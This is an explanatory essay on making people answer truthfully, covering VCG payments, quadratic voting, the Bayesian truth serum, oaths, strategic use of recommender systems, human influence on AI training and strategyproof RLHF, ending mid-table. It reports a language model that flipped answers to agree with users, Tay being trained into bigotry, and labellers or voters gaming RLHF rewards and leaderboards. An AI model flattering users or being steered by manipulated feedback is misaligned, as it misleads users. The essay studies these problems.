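Vossler and colleagues tested statistically for the same problem and found no sign of it, though their survey group was small. Wishful thinking doesn't easily explain their result either. If tree enthusiasts had talked themselves into believing that the survey mattered, the believers should have valued the trees more, but they tended to value extra length less. Another trait could still explain the result, since careful people, for example, may both take surveys seriously and watch what they spend.

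The Tucson experiment avoids the problem because the experimenters assigned the chance that a vote would count, so that chance couldn't depend on what the voters wanted. But the lowest chance they tested above zero was 20%. People who answer a ministry's survey have to guess the chance that their answers will count, and if they think it is much lower than 20%, they may not answer as the Tucson voters did.

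## Can payments, peer comparison or oaths make people truthful?

A yes-or-no vote on a single project can give people good reason to answer truthfully, but it doesn't show how strongly they feel. Two residents who would mildly enjoy a park can outvote a neighbour who would lose his garden to it. If the town wants to take his loss into account, it has to ask people how much they care, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. The town could remove that reason by charging people for the influence their answers have on the decision.

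### Charging people for the losses they cause

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have to choose between A and B. Ana would pay $5 to have A instead of B, Ben would pay $2 to have A, and Carl would pay $6 to have B. If a preference for A counts as positive, their values are +5, +2 and −6, which add up to +1, so A is better for the group. But if the group chose by adding up the values people reported, Carl could get B by claiming −8.

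Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the group still picks the option with the higher total, but each person pays for the loss their report causes the others. Ben's and Carl's values add up to −4, so without Ana's report B would have won, and they would have been $4 better off in total. Ana therefore pays $4.

| Person | Report | Total of the other two | Winner without this person | Payment |
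|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +5 | −4 | B | $4 |
| Ben | +2 | −1 | B | $1 |
| Carl | −6 | +7 | A | $0 |

If Carl claims −8, the total is −1 and B wins. But B leaves Ana and Ben $7 worse off in total, so Carl has to pay $7 for an outcome worth only $6 to him. He does better by reporting −6, accepting A and paying nothing. In terms of the menu test, he can have A for nothing or B for $7, and his report can't change either price. Ana and Ben can't change their own prices either, so the mechanism is strategyproof. A second-price auction is a special case, because the winner pays what the item would have been worth to the runner-up.

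Truthfulness is expensive here, because Ana and Ben pay a total of $5 so that the group can make a choice worth only $1 more than the alternative. The three of them can't share the money afterwards, because a refund preserves the incentive to be truthful only if a person's own report can't affect its size. If each got a third of the money, Carl would receive $1.67 after a truthful report. If he claimed −6.90 instead, A would still win, but Ana would pay $4.90 and Ben $1.90, and Carl's share would rise to $2.27.

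The mechanism also fails when people lie together. Suppose A is worth only $1 each to Ana and Ben, so that B should win. If both claim $10, A wins. Leaving out either report still gives a total of +4, so neither of them changes the result alone and neither pays anything. Carl loses $6 so that they can gain $2. One person who managed to register under two names could do the same. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, discuss why the design has been so popular among academics and so little used in practice, and they list collusion, false identities and low revenue among its weaknesses. (Facebook, which was using it to sell advertisements in 2014, is an exception.)

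Finally, what people would pay depends on their wealth as well as on how much they care. If Carl is poor, he may lose more than two rich neighbours gain, and he gets no compensation.

### A price that rises with each vote

Quadratic voting is a simpler way to charge for influence. People buy votes, or fractions of votes, for the option they prefer. The total price in dollars is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins. Groves, one of the economists behind the VCG mechanism, and John Ledyard first suggested quadratic prices for group decisions.

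Suppose a voter would pay u dollars to get her preferred option, and each extra vote raises its chance of winning by p. If she buys v votes, her expected gain is

puv − v².

Once she has v votes, buying slightly more brings her pu per extra vote and costs her 2v per extra vote, so she should keep buying until 2v = pu, or v = pu/2. If everyone has the same p, someone who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, so the vote total has the same sign as the sum of people's values.

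Other prices don't have this property. If every vote cost the same, anyone who cared enough to buy one vote would buy as many as she could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

With p = 0.2, Ana buys 0.5 votes for A, Ben buys 0.2 for A and Carl buys 0.6 for B. A wins by 0.1, as it should, and they pay only 65 cents in total. However, this depends on their agreeing about how likely a vote is to matter. If Carl thinks p is 0.3, he buys 0.9 votes and B wins.

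In *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) model voters who each know their own value and the distribution of values. In equilibrium, voters don't all have the same p, the chance that an extra vote changes the outcome. Lalley and Weyl prove that expected inefficiency still approaches 0 as the number of voters grows, on a scale where 0 means that the group always picks the better option and 1 means that it always picks the worse one.

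If people's values average zero, so that neither side has an advantage, votes are almost exactly proportional to values. Each person also buys fewer votes in a larger group, about half as many when there are 16 times as many voters.

If option A has most of the support, a single supporter of option B can sometimes buy enough votes to win. If A's supporters bought very few votes in total, many of B's supporters would find this worthwhile. In equilibrium, A's supporters therefore buy just enough votes that only someone with almost the strongest possible preference for B would try. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. If there is one, B usually wins, even though A is better for the group. The chance of this is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters.

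*Does QVSR Improve Policy RLE*, a plan for a trial in online government, cites laboratory and simulation studies in which quadratic voting produced better results for the group than majority voting. But the theorem assumes that people buy votes independently. Ten votes cost one person $100, while two friends can buy five each for a total of $50. And since people pay with money, the rich can still afford more influence than the poor.

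### Voting with a fixed budget

Some researchers avoid the problem of wealth by giving everybody the same number of credits. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested this in a survey of 3,551 American adults about ten policies, such as gun control and a wall on the Mexican border. One group had 100 credits to use on votes for or against the policies, and casting n votes on a policy used n² credits. Another answered Likert items, which ask people how strongly they favour or oppose something. A third answered the Likert items and also said how important each issue was to them.

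To measure how much people cared, the researchers entered everyone in a lottery with $100 prizes and asked how much of a prize they would give to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Quadratic votes predicted the donations better than Likert answers did. For gun-related groups, moving from one end of the scale to the other was associated with a rise in donations that was 0.59 standard deviations larger with quadratic votes than with Likert answers. The extra question about importance made no statistically clear difference. Quadratic votes also revealed differences that didn't show up in the Likert answers. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women on the Likert scale, but people who bought more votes for it were more likely to be women.

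However, people in the quadratic group had to watch a 90-second video, and 6% of them dropped out, compared with 1% of the others. *Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) found no such difference in dropout. The format also needs both a rising price for votes and a budget limit. In experiments on an online job platform, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that answers didn't differ significantly from Likert answers when either was removed.

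These surveys show that scarce credits help people express what matters to them. Scarce credits may also discourage people from claiming to feel strongly about everything their party supports. But the surveys don't show what people would do if the votes decided policy. With a fixed budget, a strategic voter should spread her votes in proportion to pu, where p is how likely her votes are to matter on an issue and u is how much she cares about it. Suppose she cares twice as much about abortion as about the minimum wage, but thinks her votes are five times as likely to matter on the minimum wage. She should cast two and a half times as many votes on the minimum wage, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that she cares about it more.

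A budget also hides differences in how much people care overall. Someone who cares deeply about all ten issues gets the same number of credits as someone who barely cares about any of them. If both spend all their credits in the same proportions, their answers are identical.

### Comparing people with their peers

Under VCG payments and quadratic pricing, people pay for influence. Peer prediction instead rewards respondents based on how their answers compare with other people's. It is useful when nobody can check an answer, for instance because it is an opinion. The best-known version is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

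Each respondent picks one of several answers and also predicts what share of people will pick each of them. Let x̄ₖ be the share who actually pick answer k, and let ȳₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. Someone who picks answer j and predicts a share of yₖ for each answer k gets a score of

log(x̄ⱼ / ȳⱼ) + α Σₖ x̄ₖ log(yₖ / x̄ₖ).

The part before the plus sign is the information score, which rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), half the respondents pick an answer. If people predicted 25%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If they predicted 75%, it is about −0.41. The rest of the formula is the prediction score, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. The researcher chooses α, the weight of the predictions.

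It isn't obvious why rewarding surprisingly common answers should make people truthful. Suppose a town asks residents whether they like a new statue. Everybody knows from experience that either 70% or 30% of people like a new statue, and thinks the two equally likely. A woman who likes this one treats her own reaction as evidence. She now thinks there is a 70% chance that it is a popular statue, so she predicts that 58% of people will like it (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%). People who dislike it predict 42%, by the same reasoning. If everyone is truthful, the information scores are as follows:

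| Residents who like the statue | Score for "like" | Score for "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.28 | −0.43 |
| 30% | −0.43 | +0.28 |

The woman puts a 70% chance on the upper row, so she expects a score of about 0.07 if she answers "like" and −0.22 if she answers "dislike". Her expected score is therefore 0.29 points higher if she tells the truth. The method works because people who hold an opinion think it is more common than other people do. She thinks the average prediction of how many people like the statue is too low, since it includes the predictions of people who dislike it.

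### What the truth serum needs

The truth is a respondent's best answer only if the others are truthful too, so the method is not strategyproof. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it also needs many respondents and a fixed set of possible answers. If α is 1, the scores always add up to zero, so a group that lies together earns the same average score as an honest one.

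The most demanding assumption is that people start from the same beliefs and differ only because of their own reactions. If one resident has lived with ten unpopular statues and another with ten popular ones, they may like the new one equally and still make very different predictions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that if people shared their starting beliefs, the researcher would need to ask only one of them for a prediction. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) argues that it is unrealistic to require people who observe the same thing to end up with the same beliefs. Its method still assumes shared starting beliefs but allows more flexibility in how people revise them. People give only their answers, and a match with another respondent earns more if the answer is rare.

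Copies of a single language model should meet the assumption more easily than people do. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum to train a model that tended to change its answers to agree with users. The model responded to each true-or-false question several times, each time giving an answer and predicting how the whole group of responses would answer. Each response's truth serum score was its reward, and training didn't use the correct answers. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

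It is less clear that the model improved for the reason Prelec's theory gives. When Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the prediction score, the improvement disappeared. But the method from *Peer Truth Serum*, which doesn't use predictions, also worked, and another version of the truth serum failed even though truthful answers are an equilibrium under it. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers made the difference, but they call this a conjecture because they compared only four methods on one set of questions.

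### When the outcome matters more than the reward

The respondents in that experiment had nothing to gain except the score, whereas people often care about the decision too. Suppose the town pays $10 a point and will remove the statue if too few people like it. A café owner finds it ugly, but it brings him tourists, so keeping it is worth $1,000 to him. Answering "like" costs him about $2.90 in expected reward. If he thinks that answer raises the chance that the statue stays by one percentage point, he lies because his expected gain of $10 exceeds the loss.

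In general, let D be what a person would gain from a different decision, q how much a lie raises the chance of that decision, and R the expected reward she loses by lying. She gains by lying whenever

qD > R.

Any score with a limited range has this problem, because R can't exceed the range while D can be as large as a person's stake in the decision. To keep the café owner honest, the town would have to pay about $35 a point, and more for a hotel owner. It doesn't know what either has at stake, so it can't tell how much is enough. If many people lie, even R becomes uncertain, because the score compares each answer with what others say, not what they think. VCG payments avoid the problem of a limited range because they charge a person who changes the decision according to what the others would lose. A person who cares more can report a higher value, but she has no reason to report more than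 her true value.

### Swearing to tell the truth

Courts usually ask witnesses to swear an oath rather than paying them to be honest. In *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2009) tried this with bidders in Paris. Before entering the laboratory, each person could sign a form headed "solemn oath", swearing on their honour to tell the truth and always give honest answers. The experimenters told people that they were free to refuse and that their earnings didn't depend on signing. In the first oath group, 17 of 18 people signed.

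The idea comes from social psychology research on commitment, which found that people tend to keep to what they have agreed to do, especially if they agreed freely and in writing. In one study, people who signed a pledge to recycle paper more than doubled the amount they recycled.

The bidders took part in second-price auctions in groups of nine. The experimenters assigned each bidder a value between 24 and 84 points, so they could tell who bid truthfully. There were four conditions, with 18 people in each: with or without the oath, and with or without payment for their results. The table shows total bids as a percentage of total value for bidders with the lowest and highest values, and the line that best fits all the bids. Truthful bidding would give 100% in both columns and a line of 1 × value + 0.

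| Group | Value of 24 | Value of 84 | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath, no payment | 145% | 101% | 0.79 × value + 16.5 |
| Payment only | 159% | 105% | 0.86 × value + 13.9 |
| Oath only | 110% | 102% | 0.97 × value + 3.7 |
| Oath and payment | 164% | 101% | 0.76 × value + 19.1 |

The oath worked best without payment. Jacquemet and colleagues think that payment gave people an outside reason to bid truthfully and so weakened the commitment they felt after signing. With only 18 people in each group, the ranking is uncertain. The oath raised the share of exactly truthful bids from 5.5% to 16%, but about 70% of bids were within 10% of the true value with or without it.

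It is also unclear whether the oath prevented lying. Without payment, bidders had nothing to gain by bidding too much, so the oath may simply have made them concentrate. The philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, whom the paper quotes, thought an oath could do no more than that. In the published version, however, Jacquemet and colleagues conclude from further tests that the oath makes people more willing to tell the truth.

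A second experiment used a good with no assigned value, the symbolic adoption of a dolphin through a donation to the wildlife charity WWF. People earned money in a quiz and then bid up to €30 for the adoption.

| | No oath, no payment | Real payment | Oath only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids of zero | 0% | 26.7% | 1.1% |
| Bids above the bidder's earnings | 47.7% | 0% | 18.9% |

Without the oath, the average bid was €17.43 when bidders didn't have to pay and €2.98 when they did. Jacquemet and his co-authors argue that both figures are misleading, because people who don't have to pay forget their budgets, while some who do have to pay bid zero just to get out of the auction. When the researchers let another group of 18 decline to take part, three declined every time, and those who did bid almost never bid zero. But people may also have declined because they didn't want to give the charity anything.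 Nobody knows what the dolphins were worth to the bidders, so the smaller number of zeros under oath doesn't prove that the bids were more accurate.

Other studies find that oaths affect survey answers too. *The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, a 2013 study of climate policy in Sweden and China, found that an oath significantly changed people's answers to questions about what they would pay. In *Referenda Under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and Shogren found that people who had signed an oath were less likely to vote for a public good in a hypothetical referendum. A truth-telling oath should have this effect if people otherwise say yes too easily, but so would an oath that only made people cautious, and it would also put off some who really wanted the good.

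*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game where they could keep more money by lying to evade tax. The researchers compared 21 oaths, which 44 experts had helped propose and select, with no oath. Ten oaths significantly raised tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best, so researchers who write a new oath have to test it.

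An oath can do less to improve honesty if most people are already fairly honest, as they were in the experiments on lying that Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled, even when the stakes were 500 times higher. But a false report in those experiments cost only the experimenter money, whereas someone who exaggerates in a policy survey may feel that she is standing up for her neighbours.

### Hiding how the answers will be used

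An organisation could instead keep quiet about how it will use the answers. A respondent who doesn't know the rule can't easily work out which lie would help her, and she may not look for one. Secrecy also takes little effort and avoids an explanation that might confuse people, as the numbers about incentives did in the experiment with red and blue urns.

However, people who don't know the rule can still guess, and some of the Quebec voters in that position reported voting strategically. A guess can also change an answer a lot. In the earlier example, a woman values a park at $40, and her answer slightly raises the chance that the town builds it. Suppose the town doesn't reveal whether it will charge her the amount she names or use a national fund. Her best answer is $100 if she thinks there is a 5% chance that she will have to pay, but $0 if she thinks the chance is 7%. Her best answer is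 $40 only if she thinks it is about 6%, so secrecy would make her truthful only by accident.

People may also react badly when they find out. In 1998, John List and Jason Shogren asked visitors to a sports card show what they would hypothetically bid for a valuable baseball card, then told them that the auction was now real. More than half immediately dropped their bids to zero. Some of them may never have wanted to pay. But Shogren, who also worked on the Paris experiments, later wrote with co-authors that many visitors could have seen the change as a "bait and switch" and bid zero to escape.

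The rule for using people's answers is hardest to keep secret from those who answer repeatedly, because they can compare what they said with what the organisation did. Colleagues who are asked every month what temperature they want will notice if the office gets warmer whenever one of them asks for 25 °C. They may then learn to exaggerate within a few rounds, as participants did in the Karlsruhe experiment on budgets, although those participants had known the rule from the start.

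If only some respondents find out the rule, they gain at the expense of the rest. If only one colleague knew that the thermostat followed the average answer, she could exaggerate to get the temperature she wanted, and the others wouldn't know to exaggerate in response.

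## Do people change their answers when a system learns from them?

A colleague who wants a warmer office can influence a thermostat that responds to her answers. Music services, shopping sites and language models also respond to what people choose, so people who know this may choose differently. Their motives depend on who will live with the result. Someone teaching a music service to pick her own songs wants it to get her tastes right, while someone teaching a program to bargain with strangers may have little at stake herself but firm views on how it should treat them.

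### Models that choose for the respondent

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to learn which features of a product people value. Respondents choose between versions that differ in, say, colour, storage and price, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate what each feature is worth to each person. Researchers could give the choices real consequences by giving people one of the versions they chose, but many of the versions don't exist yet.

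In 2007, the marketing researcher Min Ding published a method that needs only one real version of the product. The model estimates from a respondent's answers the most she would pay for that version, and the BDM procedure uses this estimate in place of her stated value. If she doesn't know beforehand which version is real, any feature might matter, so she has reason to answer every question carefully.

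Judd Kessler, Corinne Low and Colin Sullivan applied a similar idea to hiring in 2019. They asked employers to rate résumés they knew were fictional, then used the ratings to match the employers with real students looking for jobs. Employers who gave high ratings to candidates they didn't want would get worse matches. A single rating might also have led employers to mark down excellent candidates they expected to go elsewhere, so the researchers asked separately how much they would like to hire each person and how likely that person was to accept.

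Whether such methods pass the menu test depends on the model. Suppose the model gives a respondent the option with the highest estimated value on a fixed list. If truthful answers lead it to rank the list as she would, she gets her favourite by answering truthfully, and no false answer can get her anything better. Ding's method needs more than a correct ranking. It compares the model's estimate with a price, so the estimate must be correct in dollars. The respondent also has to trust the model. If she believes it will estimate her preferences incorrectly, she has a reason to adjust her answers, even if that belief is mistaken.

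### When a truthful answer gets the wrong coffee

An office coffee machine might ask each new user to rate three cups of coffee, each out of 10, and then serve whatever it predicts she will like best. One user would give black coffee 3, coffee with milk 7 and coffee with sugar 6. She finds milk and sugar together sickly and would give that cup 4. The machine doesn't ask about the combination, but adds the improvements from milk (4 points) and sugar (3 points) to her score for black coffee and predicts a 10.

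| Her rating of coffee with sugar | Prediction for milk only | Prediction for both | What she gets | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (truthful) | 7 | 10 | both | 4 |
| 2 (false) | 7 | 6 | milk only | 7 |

The false answer gets her the better cup, but the machine has now recorded that she dislikes sugar. When the milk runs out, it will serve her unsweetened black coffee, although she would much rather have sugar in it.

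Conjoint studies usually collect too few answers from each person, so the model fills the gaps with other people's preferences, which can also make it wrong. Suppose a product is worth $80 to one respondent and $50 to the average person, and the model gives her own answers and the average equal weight. If she is truthful, it estimates $65, and she misses buying at prices between $65 and $80. With prices from $0 to $100, this costs her about $1.13 on average. She would do better to answer as if the product were worth $110, which would raise the estimate to $80. Colleagues exaggerate for the same reason when a thermostat follows their average request. But she is answering many small questions about features, and she would have to understand the model to know which choices would raise the estimate by the right amount, so most respondents probably don't try.

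### Listeners who steer their recommendations

People get more practice with systems they use every day. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether listeners adapt to the program that recommends their music. They call a user naive if she reacts to each item in the way that is best for her at that moment, and strategic if she also considers what the system will show her next. For instance, a strategic user may scroll past a cat video she would enjoy because she expects watching it to fill her feed with cats. A naive user wouldn't care how the system learns or whether it will recommend anything to her later, so the experimenters varied both.

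The experimenters recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657, who used a music player for two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end. The other half believed the study was only meant to find out what people in general like. Before the second session, the experimenters told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing about the algorithm. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the recommendations.

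People liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average if they had heard that likes mattered, and 6.4 if they had heard that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song.

Cen and colleagues think a wish to please the experimenters can't explain all of this behavior, because people who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, and the instructions never mentioned those. But if people pressed the buttons to improve their own recommendations, as Cen and colleagues suggest, information about which buttons counted should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no strong sign of this.

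A listener can also rate more songs without misleading the system, for example by pressing "like" on a song she loves because she has heard that the button counts. The better evidence of false answers comes from a survey after the experiment. One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands, explaining, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others ignored songs they liked so that their feeds wouldn't fill up with similar ones. Another participant liked and disliked YouTube videos against their own taste to stay unpredictable.

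About 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because the question suggested examples, and because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, which gave widely varying results.

The Blink-182 listener was in the same position as the coffee drinker. The player had no button for "more like this, but not this song", so a false answer about the song described the listener's taste in music more accurately. People with unusual tastes have the most to correct, and Haupt and co-authors showed in a 2023 model that users may exaggerate how they differ from others. Most of these users want the system to understand them, but they can still mislead a company that treats every like as a sign of enjoyment. Cen and colleagues point out that if a new algorithm brings in more likes, users may be enjoying it more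 or trying harder to correct it.

### Teaching a machine to refuse

The listeners expected to hear the recommendations themselves. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) also studied people whose answers would train a system that only others would face. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people tend to refuse offers below about 30% of the total.

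Participants accepted or rejected 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers were labelled as coming from another participant and half as coming from an AI, but the label made no difference to the responses. In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their responses would train an AI that they would encounter in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training. The people training the AI accepted significantly fewer offers of $3 or less than the control group did, but the two groups responded similarly to higher offers.

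The trainers may simply have been bargaining for higher offers later. Each participant's bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and it would rise to 15% in the later session. If each amount came up equally often, a participant who refused every offer of $3 or less gave up only 5 cents on average. If the AI learned to offer a dollar more, she could earn an extra 15 cents later. To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with another group, whose AI would play only against other people.

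The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, so the gaps below are approximations based on its statistical test results. They are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people within a group differ from one another.

| Experiment | Who would meet the AI | Trainers | Control group | Gap in acceptance of offers up to $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | the trainer | 110 | 103 | 0.4 |
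| Second | the trainer | 127 | 101 | 0.6 |
| Second | other people | 107 | 101 | 0.7 |

People who trained an AI for others refused unfair offers about as often as people who would face it themselves, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Treiman and colleagues infer that people want AI to be fair, but note that some may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return. They also warn that people refuse fewer unfair offers when more money is at stake.

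TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the research, describes another version of the experiment in which no participant would encounter the trained AI. The results were again similar. Participants may have imagined that someone outside the study would use the AI, or the mention of training may have been enough to make them think about fairness.

In an ordinary game, a responder refuses any offer below some amount a. If influencing the AI toward fairness is worth e to her, she refuses any offer below a + e while she is training it. If a is $1.50 and e is $1, she accepts $2 in an ordinary game but refuses it when training the AI.

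### After the training stops

This is not all that happens, because people who had trained an AI kept their changed behaviour even when their responses no longer trained anything and e was therefore zero. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report this finding in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, which covers five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU press release. Participants came back two or three days after the first session, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, and the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train an AI.

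In another version, the researchers removed the picture of the webcam in case people had behaved better because they felt watched. People who were training an AI still gave up money to make it fairer.

Treiman and colleagues describe the lasting change as a habit. If so, it formed quickly, since the first session took only about five minutes. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or training may have changed their idea of an acceptable offer, which would raise *a* itself. Whatever the cause, switching the training off would no longer show a researcher how these people normally bargain.

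### Calculation or intuition?

In three experiments reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants again accepted or refused offers, but some were now training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make later. A selfish trainer who would make the proposals herself should accept every offer, because she collects the money now and teaches the AI to accept poor offers, so she can later keep $9 of the $10.

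Participants refused unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The refusals are good evidence that participants weren't following a plan to make money, but weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating, because someone could also decide after careful thought that a machine shouldn't accept bad deals. Kool had already told WashU that participants in the 2024 experiments, which didn't ask about motives, might not have been thinking about the future at all and "could just be taking the easy way out" by refusing offers that felt unfair.

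The reminders in these experiments were hard to miss, but outside the laboratory people usually agree to notices about the use of their data, often without reading them. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let participants choose whether their responses would train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training without reading. They behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who did read refused more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had much the same effect as a brief one.

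This suggests that most users of an ordinary product would not change their behaviour, and that the few who read the notice would produce different data from the rest. But people chose whether to read the notice, so those who did may have been people who refuse more offers anyway. The paper has also not yet appeared in a journal, and the research group's website, CDM Lab, lists it as submitted.

### Is a refusal false if it is meant as a lesson?

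A trainer who refuses $2 that she would otherwise accept may still be answering truthfully. Her choice determines both whether she gets the money and what the AI learns, and she picks the combination she prefers. The visitors in Tucson who voted to pay $10 for a ticket stub, knowing that they would probably get it free, were truthful in the same way.

Her refusal would mislead a developer who wants to predict how people bargain, but it may be a better guide than her ordinary behaviour for one who wants to know how a machine ought to bargain. Some systems need both kinds of answer. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, whose article GovTech republished, that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and that the result could be dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. The car has to predict what other drivers will do, even if its passengers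 would like it to drive better than they do.

Trainers may also exaggerate, though. Suppose a trainer thinks $3 is the least an AI should offer, but expects it to combine her responses with those of more tolerant people. She then has a reason to refuse $4 as well, like a voter who exaggerates under the mean rule. In the second 2023 experiment, trainers did refuse $4 more often than the control group. They may have been exaggerating, or they may have thought that a machine has no excuse for offering less than half, and we can't tell which from the refusals. The researchers hadn't explained how the AI would learn, so participants who wanted to exaggerate couldn't have worked out by how much.

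A developer could separate what people choose for themselves from what they think a machine should do by asking them directly about the norm. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judge whether each possible choice in two economic games would be socially appropriate if made by a person or by a language model. If someone accepts $2 herself but says that a machine should never offer it, the developer learns both facts. However, a person who wants to influence the machine can also exaggerate her answer about what it should do.

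People may also teach a system things they wouldn't defend as a norm. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Some users may have held those views and others may only have wanted to see what Tay would say, but it learned the same thing from both groups.

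### From volunteers to paid labellers

Theorists have modelled labellers who distort their judgements to influence a model, but none of these experiments measured whether paid labellers do so in a working training programme. The participants in the 2023 experiments resembled labellers in that they came from Prolific, a website where people do short studies for pay, but they had to give up part of a bonus to influence what the AI learned. A labeller who earns the same fee whichever of two replies she chooses can favour the one that suits her politics without losing any money.

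A labeller's employer may check her work by comparing it with other labellers' answers or with written guidelines. If she wants to keep the job, she has a reason to give the answer the checker expects. When the guidelines favour politeness, she may rate a polite reply above a blunt one that she prefers. She has given the answer her employer asked for, but the rating misreports her own taste.

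## Can a language model learn from feedback that people have reason to distort?

A labeller who favours replies that suit her politics affects what the model tells everyone who uses it. Because all the labellers' answers train the same model, whether any labeller can gain by misreporting depends on how the company combines those answers. Most work on this question is theoretical. It shows which methods reward false answers and what a company gives up by preventing them.

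### From comparisons to a reward

In RLHF, a labeller reads a prompt and two replies and picks the one she thinks is better. The company collects many of these comparisons and uses them to fit a reward, a number for each reply that is higher the more labellers like it. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If replies A and B have rewards a and b, a labeller picks A with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

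If the rewards are equal, the labeller picks reply A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. The company looks for the rewards that make the labellers' actual choices most likely, then trains the model to give replies with high rewards. Some newer methods skip the separate reward and train the model directly on the comparisons, but they use the same formula.

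The formula treats disagreement between labellers as random. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer A to B, the fitted gap is about 1. The gap would be the same if all 100 slightly preferred A and 27 picked B by accident, or if 73 loved A and the other 27 hated it.

### Pooled comparisons count wins

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out that standard RLHF combines people's preferences as a Borda count does. A Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. If labellers compare every pair of replies equally often, a reply's Borda points are the comparisons it wins. The fitted rewards have to reproduce each reply's number of wins, so they rank the replies in the same order as the Borda count. Combining preferences this way can give labellers a reason to misreport them, as Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note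 in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Suppose three labellers each compare every pair among four replies. The table shows how many comparisons each reply wins.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeller 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeller 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Labeller 1, false | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| New total | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

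Two of the three labellers like A best, but B gets the highest reward because labeller 3 puts A last. If labeller 1 falsely says that C and D are both better than B, her favourite, A, gets the highest reward instead. The company can't distinguish her from someone who really dislikes B.

Public leaderboards that rank language models by visitors' votes on pairs of replies have the same weakness. False votes can reorder models more easily when their scores are close. If two models are tied after 1,000 votes between them, one extra vote puts either ahead. If the split is 600 to 400, the trailing model needs 200 extra votes to draw level. A real leaderboard combines votes on many models, so the numbers would differ, but closely ranked models would still be the easiest to reorder.

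### How one labeller can spoil the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each reply by its features, such as how detailed or how warm it is. Each labeller gives every feature a weight, and a reply's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. She compares a fixed set of pairs, and may answer as if her weights were different. The company wants the model whose replies have the highest average value to the labellers.

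Under the paper's definition, a training method is strategyproof if no labeller can expect a better model by answering according to false weights, however the others answer. The definition uses expectations because, under the Bradley-Terry model, even an honest labeller sometimes picks the reply she likes less. Changing such a pick afterwards would correct an error rather than manipulate the result, so the definition covers only the weights behind her answers. Under the paper's looser standard, a method is ε-strategyproof if lying never gains a labeller more than ε.

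Existing methods fail even with two labellers. Suppose labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1.

| | Detail | Warmth | Worth to labeller 1 | Worth to labeller 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
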